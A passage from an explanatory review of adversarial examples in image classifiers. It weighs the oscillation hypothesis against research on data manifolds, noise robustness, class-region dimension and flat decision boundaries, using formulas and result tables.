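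A further test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The reconstructions form a surface with as many dimensions as the list has numbers: 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each adversarial change by the length of its component along this surface, and compared the average with the ratio for a random direction. They also ran attacks that had to stay on the surface:

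| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length ratio, random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length ratio, adversarial change | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed on the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the unrestricted changes were more perpendicular to the surface than a random direction. The components along the surface contributed 8%, 4% and 2% of the effect on the scores, while the surface accounts for 2.0%, 4.2% and 2.4% of the dimensions. Per dimension, the networks were about as sensitive along the surface as off it, and on MNIST they were more sensitive along it. These figures support the argument from codimension but not the model's prediction that networks develop unusually steep slopes perpendicular to the surface.

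Another problem is that the approximate surface was farther from the photographs than the adversarial examples were. Shamir and colleagues report that the reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while a successful attack needed a change of only about 0.3. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would imply a distance of about 0.55, but even that is larger than 0.3.

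The last two rows of the table provide evidence about oscillation. If a score were exactly linear, restricting an attack to the surface would multiply the distance it needs by the length ratio of the unrestricted change. The linear predictions are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the measured values are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. So the scores seem to have changed fairly steadily up to the first boundary, both along the surface and away from it. These attacks stopped at that boundary, so the results don't rule out oscillation beyond it.

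### Image datasets with a known optimal classifier

With real photographs, nobody knows what the optimal classifier would do, so a network's vulnerability might be due to the data. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, removed this uncertainty by constructing their own image distributions. They split a collection of celebrity faces by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, and fitted a statistical model to each half. Each model consists of many flat patches, ten-dimensional for faces, with a little random noise added in every direction. They then drew new images from the two models, which are somewhat blurred but recognisable. The optimal classifier picks the class whose model gives an image the higher probability. They made twelve datasets from faces and three from MNIST digits.

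Whether the optimal classifier is robust depends on the noise. If the noise is very small and equal in both classes, the optimal rule is to choose the class with the nearest patch. Let d be the smallest distance between patches of different classes. An image starts almost on its own patch and about d or more from any patch of the other class, and a change of length r alters each of these distances by at most r. As long as r is below d/2, the image stays closer to its own patch than to any patch of the other class. This argument holds in any number of dimensions.

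Unequal noise can make even the optimal classifier fragile. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. Class 2 becomes more probable once the measurement is more than 0.03 from 0, so nearly every member of class 1 is close to the boundary. When Richardson and Weiss added a small, very noisy component to each class of the male/female dataset, the average L2 change needed to alter the optimal classifier's answer fell from 3.3 to 0.9.

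Petersen and Zech's definition of adversarial examples would exclude these cases because it assumes that the person agrees with the most probable label. Here the altered face still looks male, but "female" is more probable given the data. An optimal classifier with no gaps in its data can therefore still be fragile by human judgment.

Richardson and Weiss then trained other classifiers on the 15 datasets whose optimal classifier is robust. In every case, a convolutional network was accurate but vulnerable. On the smiling dataset, fooling the optimal classifier took an average change of 3.14, but fooling the network took only 0.86. Face images altered by less than about 1.5 looked almost identical to the originals. Making the networks wider or deeper, training them for longer, or training them on up to a million images did not help.

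Kernel machines trained on the same images were much harder to fool. These were support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin, using a similarity measure that fades with distance. On the smiling dataset, fooling one took an average change of 2.23, compared with 0.58 for a linear support vector machine, which also seeks a wide margin but can only draw flat boundaries. All these figures come from attacks that may not find the smallest change that works, so the true distances could be smaller.

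The ranking was the same on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although on the CIFAR-10 pairs the robust kernel machines were on average 7% less accurate than the networks. Richardson and Weiss take their results as evidence against the argument from codimension, since the same thin surfaces in the same high-dimensional space produced both robust and fragile classifiers. The results show that codimension does not by itself make a classifier fragile, but they don't rule out Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's claim that networks in particular handle it badly.

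The noise in these datasets gives every possible image some probability, so strictly speaking no region lies outside the support. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 per pixel value. If a change of 0.86 pointed directly away from a patch, it would be 86 standard deviations long, and the probability density there would be lower by a factor of about 10^1,606. No training set would ever contain such an image, so a million more training images would add information about the patches but almost none about the places where the attacks succeed.

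### What happens when changes must stay on the surface

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the role of the data surface more directly. Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60 × 60 greyscale pictures of curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of parameters (1,200 in the version they analysed most closely) and computes the correct label from the curve's coordinates. Unlike most changes to the pixels, a change to the parameters produces another picture that the program could draw.

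Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on about 66 million squiggles, using each one once, and it labelled 98.75% of the test pictures correctly. A pixel attack with an L2 size of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut the accuracy to 12.86%. A second attack changed only the squiggle's parameters, and the program then recomputed the correct label. Because parameter changes and pixel changes have different units, they tried nine sizes of parameter attack. The most harmful one cut the accuracy to 94.8%. The error rate was therefore more than 90% lower for attacks that stayed on the surface (about 5%) than for the attack that left it (87%).

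The remaining errors were also more understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each picture's parameters were from values that would change its true label. About 6% of ordinary pictures were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the pictures the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the parameter attack tended to be near the true boundary, where people found the crossing hard to see, whereas the pixel attack succeeded on easy and hard pictures alike.

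In the most informative test, Kindermans and Staats supplied the missing data by retraining the network after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This strongly suggests that the lack of training examples off the surface was a large part of the problem.

The width of the noise may explain why the small noise in Richardson and Weiss's datasets offered no such protection. For the squiggles, an attack of 0.15 is about two standard deviations of the noise, so noisy training images often reach that far in any given direction. For the faces, attacks were up to 86 standard deviations long.

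Adding noise becomes less effective as the number of dimensions grows. With 120 × 120 pictures, a change of the same size per pixel has twice the L2 length, and the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under such an attack. Similar training has helped far less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats point out that real photographs come with fewer training examples and less certain labels. An experiment with concentric spheres also showed that errors can occur on the data surface itself. The 90% figure therefore applies to the squiggles and not to images in general.

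### Learning slowly off the surface

The data may contain information about some directions off the surface that training takes a very long time to use. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes these as directions in which the data vary only slightly. If the features that vary a lot cannot separate the classes, a robust classifier has to learn from those that vary little.

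Linear regression shows why this is slow. Gradient descent reduces the error in each direction at a rate proportional to the data's variance in that direction, and the largest variance limits the safe step size. A typical step size can fit the direction of largest variance almost immediately. In a direction with 1/10,000 of that variance, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. By then, training has usually stopped because the loss is so low.

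Haldar and colleagues prove similar results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, and for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, training for much longer made networks considerably more robust, without training on adversarial examples. So did second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss to make faster progress in the neglected directions. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, suppressed these gains.

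This account is hard to reconcile with Richardson and Weiss's finding that longer training did not help, although their networks may have needed far more steps. It also differs from the dimpled manifold model, because it holds that networks have learned too little about the directions off the surface, not that they rely on those directions to fit the labels. Neither account requires the label to change back and forth.

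### Undetermined does not mean oscillating

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, illustrate how much freedom the training data can leave a function in regions without data. For a toy dataset, they drew many functions from a Bayesian neural network, which represents a range of plausible weights rather than a single set. All of the functions matched the training data, but each took a different, "rather arbitrary" value elsewhere.

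Gal and Smith use this disagreement as a possible defence. Averaging the functions gives low confidence wherever they disagree, which indicates that the input is unlike the training data. They prove that an idealised model has no confidently misclassified adversarial examples if averaging gives it low confidence on unfamiliar inputs and it is built to be invariant to every transformation that leaves the labels unchanged.

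Functions can disagree with each other without any of them oscillating, as ten different straight lines through the same point do. The hypothesis still needs a reason why training would choose something like the striped rule over the tilted one. The circles experiment suggests that training favors something like the tilted rule in directions where the data do not vary. In those directions the first-layer weights stay random, and networks with entirely random weights are nearly linear over short distances. This evidence is only suggestive, because training changes the later layers.

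The experiments with known answers cannot settle whether oscillation explains adversarial examples, because they measure only whether an attack succeeds or how large a perturbation it needs. Training on noisy images would push away a stack of thin layers as well as a single boundary. Squiggles would be a good dataset for following attacks past the first wrong label, since its generator lets us distinguish directions on the data surface from directions off it.

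## How far random-looking images lie from class regions

Nearly every point in the input space looks like static to a person, so a network has the most room to oscillate there. But the third premise of the oscillation hypothesis requires the oscillation to come within a tiny step of ordinary photographs. Whether a network's behaviour on static matters for this premise depends on how far static lies from images a person would call a cat and from images the network classifies as a cat. For ordinary networks, the first distance is large and the second is small.

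### From noise to a photograph

Suppose a program makes a noise image by drawing each of its 3,072 values at random between 0 and 1. Where a given photograph has the brightness a, the expected squared difference between the two images is

1/12 + (a − 1/2)².

The 1/12 is the variance of the random value, and the other term comes from the photograph's own distance from mid-grey. The sum ranges from 1/12 where the photograph is mid-grey to 1/3 where it is fully dark or bright. Over all 3,072 values, the expected squared distance is between 256 and 1,024, which corresponds to a distance of 16 to 32. For a photograph whose values are typically 0.25 away from mid-grey, the distance is about 21, roughly the same as between two unrelated photographs.

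The distance varies by only about 0.2 from one noise image to the next, because it combines so many independent values. A standard attack can move an image by at most 1.74, so it cannot turn a photograph into anything like pure noise.

Measuring to the closest photograph instead of a fixed one doesn't reduce the distance much. If all photographs lay on a flat surface with k dimensions, the expected squared distance from noise to the nearest point on it would be at least (3,072 − k)/12. For k = 100, this corresponds to a distance of about 15.7.

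### From noise to a picture people recognise

People can also recognise a cat behind static, so many of the images they would call a cat are not photographs. Mixing 20% of a cat photograph with 80% noise moves the noise image one fifth of the way to the photograph, a distance of about 3 to 6. With only 8% of the photograph in the mix, the typical distance would be 1.7, about the length of the largest standard attack, although some pixels would change by more than the 8/255 limit. The distance from noise to the region people would call a cat depends on how faint a cat they can still make out.

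At 20% strength, the cat's brightness typically varies by 0.05, compared with 0.23 for the noise. Averaging over four-by-four pixel blocks reduces the noise to about 0.06, so a person might see a large shape but probably not whiskers.

People do tolerate noise much better than the networks of the 2010s did. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They gave the same task to three networks. The table shows the accuracy without noise and with noise of width 0.1:

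| | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Noise of width 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |

However, people did no better than chance when Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 1% without adding noise.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closer to measuring the distance. They used an adversarially trained network to compute image changes meant to make people see a chosen animal, then asked people which of nine animals they saw. When the starting image was uniform noise, changes with an L2 length of 30 made people choose the intended animal 70% of the time after a correction for inattention, compared with about 11% by chance. Their images have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per value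 would have a length of 30/√49 ≈ 4.3 on CIFAR-10. This is within the range estimated for the 20% blend.

The 70% probably overstates what people saw, since they had to pick one of the nine animals, and Gaziv and colleagues say the altered noise images were often unconvincing. But a better search might find shorter changes that work. The direction of the change matters, because changes of the same length that blended one photograph into another had no effect on people's answers.

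A distance of about 4 is still more than twice as long as the largest standard attack, and an actual photograph is 9 to 18 times as far away. A network could therefore oscillate wildly on pure noise and be smooth around every photograph, or the reverse. Behaviour on noise can reveal little even about nearby points. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, but it still made errors one gradient step away from the noise. Its accuracy on ordinary test images did not improve significantly.

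### Confident labels for noise

A network's own class regions can include images that look random to people. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people cannot recognise but networks label with high confidence. They used gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mutate images and keep the most successful ones. Some of the results were patterns and others looked like static, including one that a network labelled "lion" with near certainty.

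Goodfellow and colleagues replied that no such search was needed. They fed noise into several classifiers and counted any label with a probability above 50% as an error. A maxout network for MNIST made errors on 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. For CIFAR-10, the error rate was 93.4% on 1,000 images. A linear classifier for MNIST, which cannot oscillate, made errors on 59.8%. Its scores grow as an input moves away from the boundary, so points far from the data can receive very confident labels. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored patterns, made no errors.

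The CIFAR-10 network classified about half of its misclassified noise images as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues then took one gradient step from a noise image towards a chosen class. This worked every time for frogs and trucks. The success rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%, and averaged 75.3% over all ten classes.

The truck result shows that a class region can fill very little of the space and still lie close to nearly all of it. If the network confidently classifies none of 1,000 random images as trucks, its confident truck region probably fills less than about 0.3% of the noise distribution. Yet every noise image tested was one step away from that region.

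In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) found a similar imbalance using more noise images. A convolutional network for MNIST labelled most of a million noise images "8", a label that the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues never gave to noise with any confidence. Borji and Lin also gave seven ImageNet networks a million noise samples with some faint structure. Every network left at least 539 of the 1,000 classes unused, and two networks each assigned every sample to a single class. The samples were 32 × 32 pixels, much smaller than the images these networks had trained on, which may have made the imbalance worse.

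This counts against oscillation on noise. If two labels alternated in layers of similar thickness, random samples would fall into both about equally often. Geirhos and colleagues saw a similar result with heavily noised photographs, which AlexNet and GoogLeNet almost always labelled "bottle" at noise widths of 0.6 and above. Random sampling could still miss very thin layers with other labels, but the most common label for static varies very little.

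Borji and Lin also averaged the noise images that a network had assigned to each digit. Adding a digit's average to fresh noise nearly always produced the intended label, but adding it to real digits did so only 21% of the time. Class regions can therefore be much easier to reach from noise than from real data, at least with this method.

### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that the size of a network's class regions explains adversarial examples. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The term "manifold" is used loosely, since the set need not be a smooth surface. They argue that if this set fills much of the input space, every photograph lies close to it, including photographs of other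 classes.

To sample the set for "cat", their program starts from uniform noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat". It clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and stops when the probability passes 0.9. They collected a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out in different directions. If the variances along the samples' perpendicular main directions are λ₁, λ₂, and so on, it is

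(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals m when the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others. The two-nearest-neighbours method instead works locally. It compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, because these are almost equal in high dimension. It underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples.

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the second method gave at least 500. For the photographs in a single class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the second method gave about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, reasoning that volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20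 for photographs.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with lower dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and these manifolds were farther from noise. The squared distance the search travelled was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Nearly all the samples looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest dimensions.

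The search may not find the closest point, so the distances are upper limits. The distance of 600 is more than the 512 expected between two unrelated noise images, which suggests that some routes were far from the shortest.

### An ellipsoid in the cube

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show how the dimension of a perceptual manifold could affect its distance from a random image x. They replace the manifold with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid that has a randomly placed centre c.

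Each coordinate of x − c is the difference between two uniform random values, so its variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, none of this difference can be made up, which contributes (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, x is about √(d/6) away from the centre. If we treat the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes, the remaining gap is √(d/6) − R, or zero if x is inside. Adding the squares gives

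expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With d = 20, the first term alone is about 509, so the distance is over 22. With d = 3,072, the first term disappears. Salvatore and colleagues chose semi-axes between 6 and 30 to match the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's region, which makes R about 19.3. The formula gives a squared distance of about 11, whereas their simulation gives about 50. The formula's value is lower because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball, which ignores how far a random point sticks out along the short axes. Calculating with the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, in agreement with the simulation.

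Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid therefore lies a distance of about 7 from a typical noise image, four times the length of the largest standard attack. The distances measured for ordinary networks are well below 7, so the high dimension of their regions cannot fully explain why those regions are so close to noise images.

A single flat boundary can lie close to a typical noise image without any oscillation. A noise image's position along any one direction has a standard deviation of only about 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, so a typical noise image is about 0.3 from a flat boundary through the centre of the cube. The region on the other side of that boundary has all 3,072 dimensions.

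### How the starting point affects the dimension

There is a more basic problem with the figure of 3,060. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

The samples for the ordinary network started as such noise, and the search moved them only a short way, so they still had the spread of noise when it stopped. Salvatore and colleagues report that samples from ordinary networks also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that noise images lie close to images the network confidently classifies as "cat". It gives little information about the shape of the cat region as a whole.

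For the same reason, dimension and distance are not independent measurements. If a search has to travel much farther, and its movements add as much variance as the noise, spread over 100 directions, the participation ratio falls to about 360. So part of the correlation between dimension and distance across the 18 networks probably comes from the sampling method.

An informal replication that started from uniform colours instead of noise obtained a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbours dimension of about 13. A uniform colour has just three adjustable values (red, green and blue), so the low participation ratio reflects the starting images as much as the high one from noise does. It doesn't show that the cat region is three-dimensional.

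A different method also gives a high dimension, though. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of another class and searched only within a random flat slice through that image. They looked for the smallest slice in which the search could reach the target class with 50% probability. If that slice has d* dimensions, they take the dimension of the class region to be 3,072 − d*. This came to more than 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, and the kind of starting image made no difference.

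The high dimension therefore does not result only from starting at noise. But the slice method measures how large the region looks from the starting image, and a small region nearby can look as large as a big one far away. A flat boundary would again score almost the maximum, since nearly every straight line through the starting image crosses it.

Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relationship between dimension and robustness. Their networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and other common distortions, such as those in a standard corruption benchmark. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension, while random training labels lowered it. Robustness to random noise is different from robustness to attacks, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to treat high dimension as the root cause of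 adversarial examples when it accompanies so many other improvements.

The results of Salvatore and colleagues contain a similar difficulty. Adversarial training raised one network's robust accuracy from zero to 43.21%, but the dimension of its frog region, measured by participation ratio, barely fell and was still 3,016.

### The choice of threshold

The 0.9 threshold also affects networks unequally, because robust networks are less confident. They typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test photographs that they classify correctly, so a typical photograph of a cat lies outside such a network's perceptual manifold for "cat". The search has to travel farther to reach 0.9, and longer searches tend to produce lower dimensions.

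A network's confidence can change without any change in its robustness. Dividing all of its scores by 10 changes no label, but it brings the probabilities closer together, so the perceptual manifold shrinks and may disappear. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its typical confidence on photographs, or measure the distance to the label boundary.

The problem is even clearer for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a confident match when its similarity score was at least 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with simple descriptions, and white noise scores about 0.25. The resulting regions had participation ratios above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. A string of random letters produced the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign of how badly CLIP's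 perception differs from ours, but it could equally mean that the measurement reveals very little about the concept.

### What people would accept as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues also represent the human concept of a cat too narrowly. They compare everything that a network confidently calls a cat with a collection of cat photographs, but people would accept many other images as cats. If every pixel of a cat photograph were changed by an imperceptible amount, in any combination, people would still see a cat. The set of images that a person would call a cat therefore also extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

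Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio, because most of the variance still comes from the photographs, but heavier noise raises it sharply. If photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, blends with 36% photograph and 64% noise have a participation ratio of about 250, and blends with 20% photograph have one of about 1,900. The informal replication also obtained about 250, with both methods, by surrounding recognisable objects with strong noise. The figure for humans therefore depends on how much noise we include, as the distance from noise to a cat did.

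Even so, ordinary networks confidently label static as cats, and people do not. But this mismatch cannot be expressed as a comparison of 3,060 dimensions with 10.

### Large dimension without large volume

The ten class regions do not overlap, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of the image space, so Salvatore and colleagues cannot be right about all ten classes when they infer from the high dimension that a class region fills nearly all of the space. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth.

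A region can have as many dimensions as the whole input space and still fill very little of its volume. A cube with sides of length 0.9 has as many dimensions as one with sides of length 1, but in 3,072 dimensions its volume is about 10^140 times smaller. In high dimensions, a region is guaranteed to lie close to most points if it fills a substantial share of the volume, an effect known as isoperimetry. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment shows that a region can also lie close to points without filling such a share, because the classifier labelled none of the noise images as trucks, yet every noise image had an image labelled as a truck nearby.

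*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) points out that the misclassified regions near photographs must also be small, because adding random noise to a photograph rarely moves it into one.

A class region can have a high dimension whether or not the decision function oscillates. For example, a network could label thin parallel layers "cat", each 0.01 thick and repeating every 1 unit. These layers would have 3,072 dimensions and come within 0.5 of every point, while taking up only 1% of the volume. This function oscillates as the hypothesis proposes. But a single flat boundary also produces a region with 3,072 dimensions that is very close to most noise images. Neither the participation ratio nor the distance to the first confident "cat" can distinguish between the two cases.

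Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the truck class starting from photographs of other classes, and compared the distance to that class with the distance from noise. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the distance from photographs was consistently a little shorter. The distance from noise is therefore a useful guide to which networks have class regions close to photographs, even though noise lies far from photographs. But a network whose scores are steep everywhere would have short distances from both, with or without oscillation.

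## Why high dimension weakens the case for oscillation

In 3,072 dimensions, a single flat boundary can be close to an input and still be hard to hit by accident. Oscillation is therefore not needed to explain why random noise much longer than a successful attack usually leaves the label unchanged. That observation is part of the explanation's appeal, because in low dimensions errors that are close but hard to hit would suggest scattered pockets or thin layers. A nearby flat boundary is easy to hit there. For example, someone who walks five metres in a random direction will hit a long, straight wall half a metre away nearly half the time.

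### Noise and one flat boundary

Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance d from an image, and that we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every brightness value. Only the part of the noise that points along the shortest route to the boundary matters. Whatever the direction of that route, this part is also Gaussian with standard deviation s, so the noise causes an error with probability

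Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. The number of dimensions D does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is about s√D.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example. If s is 0.1 and a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be about 0.23 away. In three dimensions, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.17, so the boundary is farther away than most noisy copies. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 5.5, roughly 24 times the distance to the boundary. (The cancellation that makes random changes so much weaker than aligned ones in a linear score is the same effect.)

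The formula also implies that, for a classifier to be robust enough to keep a flat boundary at a distance of 1, it could misclassify at most about one noisy copy in 10²³ at s = 0.1, a rate too low for any test with random noise to confirm.

### The formula in trained networks

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula works for them. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, others trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used a gradient attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33 times that noise level. Most results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther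 away than predicted.

If tiny pockets caused the nearest errors, the distances to those errors should have been much shorter than predicted from the noise results, because a pocket can be right next to an image and still contain almost none of its noisy copies. However, the attack may have missed some closer errors, so the distances it found are upper limits.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the network got about 1.7% of the noisy copies wrong at s = 0.05. That error rate would put a flat boundary 0.106 from the image, and the attack found an error at 0.12. Going 0.07 farther in the same direction raised the network's confidence in the wrong label from 61% to 99%. Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. The average was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network still got it wrong. A flat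 boundary predicts this, because the average of points on one side of it stays on that side. If the errors came from scattered pockets, there would be no reason to expect their average to be an error too.

The formula does not always fit this well. At s = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the boundary for that label 0.247 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at the label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues do not report the actual share, but if it was much lower, the boundary must curve away from the photograph.

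An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern. It resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network, but in Gaussian noise with s = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It appears to have learned to threshold the pixels, treating each one as either black or white, which removes small changes but is far from linear.

### Which oscillations noise can detect

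Resistance to noise limits how finely the label can oscillate. Suppose that it alternates between right and wrong in bands of equal width along one direction, and that the image sits in the middle of a correct band. At s = 0.1, the share of noisy copies with a wrong label depends on the distance to the nearest boundary:

| Distance to nearest boundary | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
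| One flat boundary | 31% | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| Alternating bands | 50% | 31% | 13% | 2% |

If the boundary is 0.05 away, the bands are as wide as the noise's standard deviation, and the noise makes either label about equally likely. A network that is nearly always right at this noise level cannot have such bands around its images, even along a single direction.

Noise does not reveal wider bands. At a width of 0.23, the bands cause only twice as many errors as a single boundary, because there is a boundary on each side of the image. The hypothesis requires at least one label change per unit of length, so the nearest boundary could be as far as 0.5 away. At that distance, noise with s = 0.1 would cross it less than once in a million tries.

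Such bands could still exist, but only in a few directions. If the label alternated along 50 perpendicular directions, with the nearest boundary 0.23 away in each, about two-thirds of the noisy copies would cross at least one boundary. Fine bands could also lie beyond a first boundary that noise rarely reaches. Noise would almost always miss rare, tiny basins, such as those Belkin and colleagues expect around mislabelled training points.

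"A few directions" can mean several dozen. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. It also usually remained short in random directions between these 50. However, the figures for the ordinary network leave out up to 60% of the sampled directions, those in which the boundary lay outside the permitted brightness range.

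This is difficult to reconcile with a single flat boundary. The first search should find the shortest route to it, and every later direction would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. Unless the first search missed the shortest route by a wide margin, the boundary must curve around the image, or several boundaries must lie close by. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined. They regard the large, continuous region of nearby errors as evidence against both isolated pockets and sharp protrusions of the boundary.

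Noise can still fail to cross a boundary that is close in 50 directions. At s = 0.02, a noisy copy is about 1.1 from the original, but the noise has a length of only about 0.14 within any given 50-dimensional subspace. We can't tell from the experiment whether the label oscillates farther out, because Paiton and colleagues located one boundary in each direction and did not check the label beyond it.

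### Noise ten times as long as the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. They moved every correctly classified image along the gradient until its label changed. Then they made 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length and recorded whether any caused an error. They also tested ready-made ImageNet networks at ten times the attack's length.

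| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack succeeds | 90% | 53% | 94% |
| Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, at 2 times the length | 0.2% | 0.1% | not tested |
| The same, at 5 times | 2.6% | 13% | not tested |
| The same, at 10 times | 41% | 57% | 2.5% |

The figures for random changes are shares of the images on which the attack had succeeded. For the first two datasets, each figure is a median over several pairs of classes.

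Sutton and colleagues prove that a random change of length up to R crosses a flat boundary at distance d with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − d²/R²)^(D/2).

For CIFAR-10 and R = 10d, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should succeed for about 0.02% of images, but the measured figure is 41%. The flat-boundary model could still be right, because the attack followed a single gradient in a straight line, so the true distance to the boundary may be much shorter than the attack's length. If a flat boundary were at 0.61 times the attack's length, 2,000 random changes of ten times the attack's length would have an even chance of at least one success. For changes of five times and twice the attack's length, the corresponding distances are 0.31 and 0.12. The results are therefore what we would expect if the attack overshot moderately for many images and badly for a few. The extra wrong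 regions that the oscillation hypothesis predicts in other directions would also raise the figures, so these data are consistent with both explanations.

In a simple model, a classifier can be accurate, resistant to random noise and easy to attack. Each class is a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the two centres are only 0.1 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres leaves fewer than one point in a million on the wrong side. This is because, measured along the line joining the centres, a random point is typically only 0.01 from the centre of its ball, while the boundary is 0.05 away. An attacker can change a typical point's label with a step of about 0.05, but random steps of length 0.5 change only about four labels in a million.

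Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with random noise of length up to 3.2, 16 or 32. The networks became much less accurate but hardly less vulnerable to adversarial examples. The loss of accuracy is not surprising, because the longer noise exceeded the typical distance between two photographs. By contrast, Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved robustness moderately, and Kindermans and Staats found that it improved robustness greatly on their squiggles.

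### Isoperimetry

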